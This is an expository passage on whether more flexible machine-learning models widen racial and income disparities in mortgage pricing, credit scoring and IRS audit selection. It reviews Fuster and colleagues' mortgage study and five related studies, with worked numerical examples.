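Mortgage records avoid two weaknesses of the public datasets, because they cover millions of borrowers and show who fell behind on payments. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used 9.37 million American home loans from 2009 to 2013 to ask how racial groups would fare if lenders replaced logistic regression with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain. They attributed this mainly to flexibility, meaning the new model fits the true relationship between the predictors and default more closely. The other possible cause was triangulation, in which a model recovers the effect of race from permitted predictors.

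Splitting the prediction gap into an inherited part and a misspecification part cannot settle this question. The best possible predictor also triangulates, so a model that moves closer to it reduces misspecification whether it does so by fitting a curve or by triangulating.

The abstract of the published *Journal of Finance* article reports the same main findings as the earlier versions. The detailed figures below come from those earlier versions, chiefly a 2018 draft, a March 2020 draft and slides from September 2020.

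### Why a better model creates winners and losers

The study starts from a lemma about a lender that moves from one class of models to a wider class containing it, and picks the model with the lowest mean squared error from each. The new predictions are a mean-preserving spread of the old ones, which means they have the same average but vary more. If any predictions change, some borrowers' predicted risk rises and other borrowers' falls.

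The proof is short if each class includes all constants and all weighted sums of its own members, as linear regressions do. Let f₁ be the old model, f₂ the new one and u = f₂ − f₁ the change in a borrower's prediction. Least squares leaves errors that average zero and are uncorrelated with every model in the class. Both y − f₁ and y − f₂ therefore average zero and are uncorrelated with f₁, and so is their difference, u. It follows that

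E[f₂] = E[f₁]

Var(f₂) = Var(f₁) + Var(u)

The mean squared error also falls by exactly Var(u), so the gain in accuracy equals the average squared change in predictions.

In the lending example with three income levels, replacing the straight line with a flexible model leaves the average prediction at 17.5% and raises the standard deviation from 3.8 to 4.3 percentage points. Economists often use "mean-preserving spread" in a stricter sense, which requires the changes to average zero among people with the same old prediction. The proof above does not guarantee this, and the lending example does not meet the stricter definition because the flexible model's highest prediction is 20%, below the line's highest of 20.9%.

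The changes average zero over all borrowers, but not necessarily within each group. Which groups gain depends on their members' predictor values.

### The same pattern from two causes

Fuster and colleagues illustrate this with two diagrams, each with one predictor, x, and two groups, red and blue. In the flexibility diagram, risk follows an upward-bending curve in x, and group membership has no effect of its own. Blue borrowers' values of x are more spread out, so a straight line underestimates their risk on average, as it did for the higher-variance group in the earlier example of y = x². Their average predicted risk therefore rises when the lender fits the curve instead.

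In the diagram for triangulation, the true relationship is a straight line within each group, but blue borrowers are riskier than red borrowers with the same x. Both groups have the same average x, so x has no linear correlation with group membership, and a linear model averages the two groups' risks. But blue borrowers are more common at the extremes, so an extreme x is a sign that the borrower is blue. A nonlinear model therefore predicts higher risk there, even though the true relationship has no curve.

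Some numbers show how alike the two cases can look. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and x is normally distributed around 0, with variance 1 for red borrowers and 4 for blue ones. At any given x, blue borrowers' risk is 1 percentage point higher. The table shows how much of this extra point each model adds to a borrower's predicted risk. (Any straight-line effect of x itself is the same in both models.)

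| Value of x | Share of borrowers who are blue | Linear model adds | Nonlinear model adds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| −1 or 1 | 42% | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| −2 or 2 | 69% | 0.50 | 0.69 | +0.19 |
| −3 or 3 | 94% | 0.50 | 0.94 | +0.44 |

Switching to the nonlinear model raises the predicted risk for half the blue borrowers and 17% of the red ones. The prediction gap widens from 0 to 0.16 points.

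Now suppose that group membership has no effect and that the true risk at each x follows the curve in the fourth column. The nonlinear model makes the same predictions as before, and the same people gain and lose, but the cause is now flexibility alone. Comparing the two models' predictions would not distinguish the two cases.

The cases differ when each borrower's group is added to the model. The predictions stay the same if risk depends only on x, but the gap between groups rises from 0.16 points to 1 if being blue adds a point of risk. Fuster and colleagues use this difference in their test by fitting their models both with and without race.

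### The loans and the models

The researchers took race, ethnicity and income from the reports that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act and linked them to credit scores, loan terms and repayment records from McDash, a commercial database. The loans were conventional fixed-rate mortgages of less than $1 million that lenders either kept or sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years, and 0.74% of the loans met this definition.

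The study compares three models:

- The simple logit, a logistic regression, gives income, credit score and the ratio of the loan to the home's value a straight-line effect on the log-odds of default.
- The nonlinear logit sorts the same three variables into bins, such as $25,000 bands of income and 20-point bands of credit score, and gives each bin its own coefficient. It can follow curves but has no interactions among these three variables.
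- The random forest combines 500 decision trees, which choose their own cut-points and can represent interactions.

All three models also use details such as the loan's size, purpose and term, the state, the year and the borrower's interest rate relative to the market average. The researchers describe the nonlinear logit as closer to standard industry practice, so they mostly compare it with the forest. Because the nonlinear logit can already fit curved relationships, much of the forest's added flexibility is probably its ability to model interactions between predictors.

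The researchers trained the models on 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The table gives the test results from the 2018 draft. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Average precision summarises the share of borrowers flagged as likely defaulters who do default. R² is the share of the variance in outcomes that the model explains. It is low because defaults are rare and hard to predict.

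| Model | AUC | Average precision | R² without race | R² with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple logit | 0.852 | 0.0589 | 2.45% | 2.46% |
| Nonlinear logit | 0.857 | 0.0598 | 2.80% | 2.81% |
| Random forest | 0.863 | 0.0630 | 3.23% | 3.29% |

When race is excluded as a predictor, the forest's R² is about 15% higher than the nonlinear logit's, and its average precision is about 5% higher. The gains in the 2020 slides are nearly the same, at 14.3% and 5.1%. The forest had the higher AUC in all 500 random resamples of the test data, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. Boosted trees gave similar results.

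The comparison favours the forest in one respect, because the researchers recalibrated its probabilities but not those of the logits. A forest's raw probabilities are noisy, so the researchers adjusted them with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve that matches scores to observed default rates. When they split mean squared error into parts, the forest did far better on calibration, but the nonlinear logit did better on resolution, which measures how well a model separates people with high and low default rates. The forest's advantage in R² therefore came from calibration, and recalibrating the logit might have captured some of it. The forest also had a higher AUC, which depends on how a model ranks borrowers and hardly at all on calibration. This suggests that calibration was not the forest's only advantage.

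The draft also reports that the logit's predictions were more spread out than the forest's, the reverse of what the lemma implies. The lemma assumes models that minimise squared error, whereas logistic regression minimises a different loss. The result therefore doesn't contradict the lemma, but the lemma is only a rough guide to these models.

### Who gained and who lost

In the study, a borrower gains if the forest predicts a lower risk of default than the nonlinear logit does. In an article on the economic policy website VoxEU, the researchers reported that about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers gained, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. More than half of all borrowers can gain even if the average prediction stays the same, because many small reductions can offset fewer large increases.

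To see where the increases occur, the researchers plotted predicted risk against income and credit score for 30-year, $300,000 mortgages made in California in 2011. The forest's predictions rose much more steeply than the logit's where income and credit score were both low, and minority borrowers were more common there. This is the pattern flexibility would produce with two predictors, though the plot alone cannot rule out triangulation.

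If the logit underestimated the risk of a borrower who loses in this sense, the forest's higher estimate may be more accurate.

The researchers also tested how well each type of model predicted whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic from the same predictors. The AUC was about 0.75 for all three. The R² was 6.1% for the simple logit, 6.2% for the nonlinear logit and 8.1% for the forest, 31% higher than for the nonlinear logit. The March 2020 draft puts this advantage at only 10.8%. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) also found, in other credit data, that machine learning predicted minority status better than a logit. Triangulation is therefore possible, but whether it matters depends on how much race adds to predictions of default.

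### What the race-blind model gets wrong

In the 2018 draft, adding race to the nonlinear logit raised the average predicted default rate for Black borrowers from 1.6% to 1.9% and lowered it for Asian borrowers from 0.6% to 0.4%.

These shifts show the race-blind model's average errors. Like least squares, logistic regression as usually fitted makes errors average zero in the training data for any group that has its own indicator. The figures with race included should therefore be close to the true rates. Without race, the model underestimated Black borrowers' risk by about 0.3 percentage points, or a sixth of the true level, and overestimated Asian borrowers' risk by about 0.2 points, or half the true level. The predicted gap between the two groups was 1.0 point when it should have been 1.5.

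A lender that used the race-blind model to set interest rates would therefore charge Black borrowers less, on average, than their default risk implied. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) later found an error in the same direction at an American online lender.

The shift does not show why the model erred, because a race indicator corrects a group's average error whether the cause is noisy predictors, a missing interaction or an omitted influence such as savings. Its coefficient therefore does not measure the effect of race itself.

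### Dividing the gain in accuracy

To separate flexibility from triangulation, the researchers split up the total improvement from the race-blind nonlinear logit to a random forest that includes race. One route adds race to the logit first and then switches to the forest. They argue that if triangulation were the main reason for the forest's success, most of the improvement on this route should come from adding race. The other route switches to the forest first and then adds race.

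In the table above, the total gain in R² is 3.29 − 2.80 = 0.49 percentage points. If race comes first, it adds 0.01 points, or 2% of the gain, and the forest adds the other 98%. If the forest comes first, it adds 0.43 points, or 88%, and race adds 0.06, or 12%.

Race contributes six times as much to the forest as to the logit, probably because the forest can combine race with other predictors. The researchers later added a middle step to the route that begins with race. In this step, the effects of the logit's other predictors can differ between racial groups. The table shows the resulting shares from the 2020 slides, rounded to whole percentages.

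| Measure of accuracy | Race first: race | Race first: interactions with race | Race first: forest | Forest first: forest | Forest first: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 6% | 2% | 92% | 90% | 10% |
| Average precision | 9% | 22% | 69% | 94% | 6% |
| R² | 3% | 4% | 92% | 93% | 7% |

The forest accounted for 92% to 93% of the improvement in R² in either order, and for about 90% of the improvement in AUC. The split is less clear for average precision, where race and its interactions account for 31% of the improvement if they come first but only 6% if they come last. Average precision gives most weight to the borrowers whom a model ranks as riskiest, so the predictors' effects may differ most between groups among those borrowers. But average precision improved by only about 0.004 in total in the 2018 results, so small changes in the scores can shift these shares substantially.

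### Why the shares depend on the order

The division is not unique because the accuracy gained by adding race depends on how flexible the model already is. A flexible model may have recovered some of the effect of race from other predictors, leaving less for race to add. But it may also combine race with other predictors, so that race adds more. Which effect is larger can depend on the measure of accuracy.

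The cause is certain in the example of the red and blue borrowers, so the example shows what each order measures. The table gives the share of the R² gain attributed to group membership.

| What determines risk, apart from any straight-line effect of x | Group added first | Group added last |
|---|---|---|
| A curve in x, with no group effect | 16% | 0% |
| A group effect, with no curve | 100% | 84% |

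When risk follows a curve and the group has no effect on it, adding the group first still gives the group 16% of the credit, because the group partly stands in for the missing curve. When risk depends only on the group, adding the group last gives flexibility 16% of the credit, even though the flexible model only triangulates.

Adding race last therefore counts triangulation as flexibility. A small share for race in that order could mean that race hardly matters or that the forest has already recovered most of its effect from other variables. Adding race first is the better test, because the forest gains little by inferring race once race is a predictor. Race's share is then 3% of the gain in R², or 8% with interactions, which is good evidence that triangulation explains little of that gain. For average precision the share is 31%, so triangulation could explain more of the gain.

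A researcher could average the two orders to get a single figure, but that would be a convention and not identify the true cause. Both orders also end with a model that uses race, which lenders are not allowed to do. A lender would want to know how much of the smaller gain from the race-blind logit to the race-blind forest comes from triangulation, and neither order isolates that share.

### A share of accuracy is not a share of the gap

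The decomposition splits an improvement in accuracy into parts, while the original question was why some groups gained less. By the lemma, the accuracy gain is the average *squared* change in predictions. The change in the prediction gap is the difference between two groups' average changes, and increases and decreases cancel within each average.

Suppose a flexible model, by fitting a curve, raises half the predictions in each group by 1 point and lowers the other half by 1 point. Through triangulation, it also adds 0.2 points to every prediction in group B and subtracts 0.2 from every prediction in group A. The average squared change is 1 + 0.04, so triangulation accounts for less than 4% of the accuracy gain but all of the 0.4-point change in the prediction gap.

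In the mortgage data, too, adding race to the nonlinear logit raised R² only from 2.80% to 2.81% but widened the prediction gap between Black and Asian borrowers by half. Race's small share of the gain in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that triangulation had little effect on the gap.

The race-prediction results support the researchers' conclusion more directly. As in the insurance example, if a group effect is the same for everyone, a model recovers a share of it equal to the R² from predicting the group. That R² was about 6% for the nonlinear logit and 8% for the forest, so the forest could recover only about an additional 2% of the effect. Even if being Black or Hispanic raised the risk of default by one percentage point, the extra triangulation would widen the prediction gap by only 0.02 percentage points. This calculation is rough, and triangulation could matter more if the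 effect of race were concentrated among borrowers whose race was easy to infer from their other characteristics.

A full answer would separate the part of the gap due to triangulation from the rest. For instance, the researchers could train a forest that includes race, then average its predictions for each borrower over a fixed racial mix, as the insurance proposal did for sex. The gap in these averaged predictions would reflect the forest's better fit but not triangulation. Subtracting it from the race-blind forest's gap would give the part due to triangulation.

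The published abstract attributes the increased disparity in interest rates primarily to flexibility. The low R² for predicting race makes this plausible, but the split of accuracy gains between flexibility and triangulation would not establish it alone.

### Interest rates in a simulated market

A change in predicted risk affects borrowers only through a lender's decisions. Fuster and colleagues therefore simulated a market in which competing lenders all use the same model and make no excess profit. The value of a loan to a lender is

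NPV = [(1 − P)(1 + R)L + P·L̃] / (1 + ρ) − L

where L is the amount lent, R the interest rate, P the probability of default, L̃ what the lender recovers after a default, and ρ the lender's cost of funds. Competition drives the rate down to the point where this value is zero. The probability P rises with R, because higher payments are harder to meet, so for some borrowers no rate is high enough to cover the risk. The lender rejects them.

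The researchers assumed that after a default the lender recovers 75% of the home's value, or the full debt if that is less, minus costs equal to 10% of the loan. Suppose someone borrows $100 against a home worth $125, and the lender's funds cost 4%. After a default, the lender recovers $83.75. To break even over a single period, the lender must charge 5.1% if the probability of default is 5%, and 6.3% if it is 10%.

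Estimating how P responds to R is difficult because lenders charge riskier people more, so in the raw data a higher rate appears to cause more default than it does. Using earlier causal estimates, the researchers concluded that the raw relationship was about 1.7 times too strong and scaled it down. They also limited this part of the study to fully documented loans sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, for which lenders were less likely to have relied on information missing from the data.

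The table shows the simulated results. Rates are in percentage points relative to the market average, so a negative number means a cheaper loan.

| Group | Accepted: logit | Accepted: forest | Average rate: logit | Average rate: forest | Spread of rates: logit | Spread of rates: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 | 0.274 | 0.322 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 | 0.296 | 0.356 |
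| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 | 0.333 | 0.414 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.365 | 0.461 |

The spread is the standard deviation of rates within the group. The lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2021) still gave the same figures in April 2021.

The forest accepted more people in every group, with the largest increase for Black borrowers. The acceptance gap between white non-Hispanic and Black borrowers narrowed slightly, from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points. The gap between white non-Hispanic and Hispanic borrowers stayed at 4.7 points.

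The differences in interest rates, by contrast, were larger with the forest than with the logit. Black borrowers' average rate exceeded that of white non-Hispanic borrowers by 0.105 percentage points with the logit and 0.150 with the forest. For Hispanic borrowers, the difference rose from 0.052 to 0.082. These increases are proportionally large but small in dollar terms. On a $300,000 mortgage, the 0.045-point increase in the difference between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers would add about $135 to the difference in first-year interest.

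Part of the increase comes from risky borrowers whom the forest accepts but the logit would have rejected. They pay about one percentage point more than the market average. But the gap also widened among borrowers whom both models accept. In that group, Black and Hispanic borrowers together paid 0.06 percentage points more than white and Asian borrowers under the logit and 0.09 more under the forest.

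Rates also became more unequal within groups, with the standard deviation rising by 26% among Black borrowers and 20% among white non-Hispanic borrowers. Despite the higher average, loans became cheaper for some Black borrowers whose risk the logit had overestimated.

### Selected loans and an unusual period

Everyone in the data had already received a mortgage, so the 22% of Black borrowers whom the simulated lenders reject using the logit had all been approved by real lenders. The finding about acceptance therefore doesn't show what would happen to applicants whom real lenders rejected, for whom a better model might matter most.

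This selection could also distort the models. Suppose lenders approved people with low credit scores only if they had large savings, which the data do not record. Low-score borrowers in the data would then default less often than low-score applicants in general would. If lenders applied this requirement more strictly to one racial group, the estimated relationship between race and default would also be wrong. This limitation is common in the field. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), which also studies mortgages, says it is standard practice to train and test models on loans that lenders made.

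The simulated market leaves out much of what determines a real borrower's rate. In the simulation, all lenders switch models at once and compete away any extra profit, and the same people apply before and after the change. If only one lender adopted the forest, it could keep part of the benefit as profit, or attract the borrowers whom its competitors overcharged.

The loans date from 2009 to 2013, after the financial crisis, when American lenders were unusually cautious. Only 0.74% of the loans defaulted, so even this very large dataset contains only about 69,000 defaults. The test loans were a random selection from the same years as the training loans, so the results show how well the forest predicts under the conditions it was trained on. A lender that adopted it would be making loans in later years, when house prices, unemployment and the mix of applicants could differ.

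## Other studies of credit and tax records

The mortgage study found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a more flexible model. Five other studies of credit files and tax returns seem to conflict with it and with one another, but the studies measured different gaps and started from different models. In two of the five, group differences in accuracy hardly changed, and in a third they narrowed. In the fourth, the researchers needed separate approval rules to close the gap. In the fifth, flexible models moved tax audits from high-income to middle-income people.

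### Noisier scores for some groups

*How Costly is Noise?*, by the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, examines how well a commercial credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default among different groups of American mortgage applicants. It uses credit records from 2009 to 2017 for 50 million people. The figures below come from the June 2021 version, and Blattner and Nelson updated the paper in 2024.

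Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson counted any applicant as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years of applying. About 90% of rejected applicants had some other credit. The measure is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default, since only 35% of the approved applicants who fell behind on their mortgage also met this definition.

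The score's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. It was 0.787 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes and 0.868 for the rest. (The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses.)

AUC depends partly on how much risk varies within a group, so a lower AUC does not always mean a worse score. In the lending example, the best possible predictor has an AUC of about 0.60 in group A, where risks are 10% and 20%, but 0.50 in group B, where everyone has the same risk.

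Blattner and Nelson divide the possible causes of prediction error into three:

- approximation error, when one model for everyone misses a relationship that differs between groups;
- data error, when the credit file lacks information that better records could supply;
- irreducible error, when default would be hard to predict even with ideal records.

For a model that has only today's credit files, the last two both belong to noise.

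To test for approximation error, the researchers trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using 35 variables for the logit and 219 for the machine-learning models. They then fitted separate models for each group and, in another test, gave the groups equal weight in training.

| Model | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap | Gap between income groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.086 |
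| Logit | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Random forest | 0.879 | 0.833 | 0.046 | 0.073 |
| Boosted trees | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Boosted trees, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| Boosted trees, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Boosted trees ranked minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore ranked everyone else, but they raised AUC by similar amounts for both groups, so most of the gap remained. Training a separate model for each group or weighting the groups equally made almost no difference.

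This is good evidence that the shared model was not what made minority applicants harder to rank, but it does not rule out a gap in mean error. If a model overestimated every minority applicant's risk by 2 percentage points, their ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUC within the group. Mean squared error does reflect such mistakes. By that measure, the gap between minority applicants and others was 0.054 with the logit and 0.047 with boosted trees.

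The contents of the credit files explained more of the disparity. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was also lower for people who had defaulted before. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default.

Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file. Differences in the mix of files accounted for 46% of the AUC gap between minority and other applicants, and 53% of the gap between income groups. The rest was concentrated among people with no past default, and adding payday loan records did not reduce it. Minority and low-income applicants with clean records were more likely to move into default, and the researchers suggest that less stable incomes may be the reason.

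Thin credit files can also stay thin, because people who are refused credit have fewer chances to build a record. Their next score is then less precise as well.

### What equally precise scores would change

To estimate what this noise costs applicants, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender. The lender sees two signals of an applicant's risk, the credit score (s₁) and all other information (s₂). Each equals the true risk plus random noise. The lender's best estimate is a weighted average:

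(h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ + h₀μ) / (h₁ + h₂ + h₀)

Here μ is the average risk in the applicant's group. The weights h₁ and h₂ are the precisions of the two signals, meaning one divided by the variance of each signal's noise, and h₀ is one divided by the variance of true risk within the group. The noisier the signals, the more the lender relies on the group's average. If that average falls below the standard for approval, noise causes the lender to reject some applicants who deserve a loan.

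To find out how much information lenders have, the researchers used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their lending to lower-income areas. The extra loans show how risky the borrowers at the edge of approval are. If lenders could not judge risk at all, these borrowers would default as often as the average borrower. Their estimated default rate was higher, at 6.9% compared with an average of 5.5% among minority borrowers, and 6.3% compared with 4.2% among other borrowers.

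The standard deviation of the noise in the score was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. The paper then simulates a market in which the score is equally precise for everyone and nothing else about the applicants changes.

| | Approval rate now | With equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority applicants | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Minority applicants | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| *Gap (points)* | *17.1* | *9.1* |
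| Higher-income applicants | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Low-income applicants | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| *Gap (points)* | *17.8* | *17.0* |

According to the paper's abstract, equal precision would cut disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half. For approval rates, this is true for minority applicants but not low-income applicants.

The estimates suggest that a lender relying only on the score would give it a weight of 87% for minority applicants and 98% for others. If minority applicants' scores were as precise as other people's, their weight would rise to 97%. For low-income applicants, equal precision would raise the weight only from 90% to 93%, because their scores are not much noisier than other people's. But low-income applicants' true risks vary much less, which probably explains a good part of their lower AUC.

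The low-income results are also less certain, because the estimated default rate for borrowers at the edge of approval, 13.8%, has a standard error of 7.9 points. In both comparisons, the simulated lenders adjust for the applicant's group or for the precision of each applicant's score. American law forbids lenders to use race in this way.

### A machine-learning score and a commercial one

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute the conclusion that better models do little for under-served groups. They used credit files from a nationally representative panel of 1 million American households and made predictions for 2006 to 2016. Their model combines a neural network with boosted trees and uses 79 credit-file variables. They compared it with a widely used commercial score. Both predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years.

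| Group | AUC, commercial score | AUC, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 or over | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The new model was more accurate for every group, with the largest improvement for people with low incomes. The AUC gap between minority and other borrowers fell from 0.062 to 0.029, and the gap between income groups fell from 0.132 to 0.053.

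The commercial score grouped people with very different risks. Among those the commercial score rated subprime, the default rate was 48% for people the new model also rated subprime and 17% for people it moved up one band.

The researchers also measured each person's percentile rank from riskiest to safest. Compared with everyone else, people in the lowest fifth by income rose 4.5 percentiles under the new model, and people under 30 rose 2.3. People in ZIP codes with a Black and Hispanic majority rose 1.0. Ranks are relative, so other borrowers moved down.

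The gains went mainly to people who later repaid. The regression estimates imply that residents of majority-minority ZIP codes who did not default rose 2.5 percentiles on average, while those who did fell 3.5.

The result for minority borrowers reversed when the researchers matched the files to mortgage records, which report race directly. In this smaller sample, Black and Hispanic borrowers fell 1.1 percentiles relative to others, while low-income and young borrowers still gained. Albanesi and Vamossy point out that conventional scores favor people with several kinds of credit, including a mortgage, and that their model gives this less weight. Their model also gives the length of a person's credit history about half the weight it has in conventional scores, which helps young borrowers.

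They attribute the narrower AUC gaps to the new model's better performance on poor records. The commercial score was much less accurate for people with thin files, past delinquencies or no mortgage, but the new model was almost equally accurate for people with and without these characteristics. If minority borrowers had the same mix of long and short credit histories as others, the commercial score's AUC for them would rise by 0.019, and the new model's by only 0.004.

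This shows that the commercial score did not capture all the usable information in the files. The study does not establish that the new model captured more because it was more flexible, since the two models also differed in other ways. The researchers retrained the new model every quarter and chose its variables themselves, whereas commercial scoring companies may restrict their models to make them easier to explain.

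The population studied may also matter. Albanesi and Vamossy included people already in default, many of whom are easy to predict because 85% of those in default in one quarter were still in default in the next. Because minority and low-income borrowers are more likely to have delinquencies on file, better predictions for people already in default would raise these groups' AUC the most. Those improvements would be of little use to a lender choosing among people who are up to date with their payments.

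### Changing the model and changing the cut-off

British evidence is closer to Blattner and Nelson's. *Algorithmic fairness in credit scoring* (Bono, Croxson and Giles, 2021) used the detailed credit files of 800,000 UK borrowers to simulate a switch from a logit to ensemble methods, which combine many models. It compared overall accuracy and error rates between groups defined by gender, race, health and area deprivation.

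The ensembles were more accurate overall. The logit performed differently for some groups, and switching to the ensembles neither worsened nor removed these differences. One would expect this if the differences came mostly from the data. But equal changes in error rates would not guarantee equal changes in predicted risk, so the study does not contradict the mortgage study's finding about interest rates.

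If a new model leaves a gap in place, a lender could change its approval rule instead. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) tested this for residents of low- and moderate-income areas, meaning census tracts where the median income is below 80% of the surrounding metropolitan area's. The study appeared in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2022 working paper.

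The researchers used American credit files from 2000 to 2021 and, unlike Albanesi and Vamossy, excluded people already in default. They compared boosted trees with a logistic regression that sorted each variable into bins, as the mortgage study's nonlinear logit did. Boosted trees predicted default better overall, but both models did worse in lower-income areas.

The paper measures disparity by the true positive rate, which is the lender's approval rate among people who will repay. With boosted trees and a single cut-off, this was 85% in lower-income areas and 91% elsewhere. Lowering the cut-off for lower-income areas raised their rate to 91% but also led the lender to approve more people who would default.

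To estimate what a lower cut-off for one group would cost a lender, Meursault and colleagues assumed that one default loses as much as four repaid loans earn. A lender then breaks even on a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying. If the scores are accurate, a cut-off below 80% for one group means making some loans at an expected loss.

On a scale where 1,000 is the highest profit, logistic regression with one cut-off earned just under 990 and left a gap of 7 points in true positive rates. Boosted trees with separate cut-offs closed the gap and earned just under 995. Closing the gap cost about 0.6% of profit, which was less than the better model added. A lender that made both changes would therefore earn more, but one that already used boosted trees would lose profit by adding separate cut-offs.

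The paper's figures for borrowers do not fit this account. In lower-income areas, correct approvals rise from 58.6% to 68.2% of residents, and approvals of future defaulters rise from 2.3% to 4.1%. If four repaid loans offset one default, those changes would increase profit. The rise in correct approvals is also larger than a gap of 6 or 7 points would require, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

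It is also unclear whether lenders could lawfully use separate cut-offs, because living in a lower-income area is correlated with race. The researchers suggest that special-purpose credit programmes, an exception in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, might be a place to start.

### Tax audits and the choice of what to predict

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), a study of tax records conducted with the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that using more flexible models had a large effect on who was selected for audit. Vertical equity means appropriately different treatment for people in different circumstances, such as taxpayers with different incomes.

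The data came from 71,900 IRS audits of randomly selected tax returns for 2010 to 2014. Random selection avoids the main weakness of lending data, because the outcomes do not depend on whom an earlier model or official chose. People with high incomes were the most likely to underpay by at least $200, and they also underpaid the most on average.

The researchers trained each model on part of the sample and used it to rank the remaining returns. They then selected the top 0.644%, which matches the average audit rate in those years. For the simple model, they used linear discriminant analysis, which separates two classes with a weighted sum of the predictors and resembles the method the IRS has historically used. The table shows the results scaled up to the whole country for one year.

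| Model | What it predicts | Extra tax found | Audits finding no significant underpayment | Whom it selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | Chance of underpaying | $6.1bn | 12.8% | More people at higher incomes |
| Random forest | Chance of underpaying | $3.1bn | 3.5% | Lower-middle and middle incomes |
| Boosted trees | Chance of underpaying | $4.1bn | 4.2% | Mostly middle incomes |
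| Random forest | Amount underpaid | $10.2bn | 23.3% | More people at higher incomes |
| Boosted trees | Amount underpaid | $10.2bn | 20.0% | More people at higher incomes |

The flexible models trained to predict the chance of underpaying were much better at identifying people who had underpaid. But the audits they selected brought in less money, and the random forest selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. When Black and colleagues trained the same kinds of model to predict the amount underpaid instead, audits shifted back to high-income people and revenue more than doubled.

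Suppose, for example, that half of taxpayers have middle incomes and half have high incomes. In the middle-income group 40% underpay, compared with 60% in the high-income group. The agency can audit 1% of all returns. A simple model based only on income would rank every high-income return first, so all the audits would be of high-income taxpayers, and 60% of them would find an underpayment.

In 4% of middle-income returns, a flexible model detects an error that has a 98% probability of being an underpayment. High-income returns are more complicated, so the model never assigns any of them a probability above 70%. The agency therefore audits only middle-income returns, although the average prediction is still 40% for that group and 60% for the high-income group. The prediction gap is the same as before, but the top of the ranking has changed, and only the top matters when the agency can audit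 so few people.

Suppose those middle-income errors average $1,500, while a high-income underpayment averages $20,000. The expected underpayment is 0.98 × $1,500 = $1,470 for the middle-income returns and 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000 for a typical high-income return. A model that ranks people by this amount selects the high-income group.

Black and colleagues likewise conclude that when underpayment is harder to predict at high incomes, ranking people by their probability of underpayment tends to put those whose mistakes are easiest to find at the top.

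Correcting the classifier's results worked less well than changing its target. Requiring the random forest to have equal true positive rates across income groups cut revenue from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion. A requirement that audit rates never fall as income rises cost only about $50 million, and revenue stayed near $3 billion.

Selecting audits by the predicted amount of underpayment also has drawbacks. About one in five of these audits found no significant underpayment, and together they cost the IRS an estimated $500 million, compared with $80 million for the audits selected by the flexible classifiers. The IRS checks many low-income returns by mail, whereas audits of high-income people often require specialists and interviews. An audit in the highest income group could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind.

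When the researchers instead fixed the budget at $125 million and chose the audits with the best return per dollar, every model selected mostly low-income people. This resembles the IRS's audits in 2014, so its limited budget may have mattered more than its model. But the IRS's methods are confidential, and random audits tend to miss some evasion by people with very high incomes.

### Why the studies disagree

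The table summarises what happened in each study when the model became more flexible.

| Study | Starting model | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage study | Logit with binned variables | Predicted risk and interest rates | Gaps in interest rates widened |
| *How Costly is Noise?* | Logit with fewer variables | AUC by group | Gap almost unchanged |
| Bono and colleagues | Logit | Accuracy and error rates by group | Differences remained |
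| Albanesi and Vamossy | Commercial score | AUC and rank by group | AUC gap narrowed; most groups studied rose |
| Meursault and colleagues | Logistic regression with binned variables | Approval of people who would repay | Gap remained until the cut-offs changed |
| Black and colleagues | Linear discriminant | Audit rates by income | Audits moved to middle incomes |

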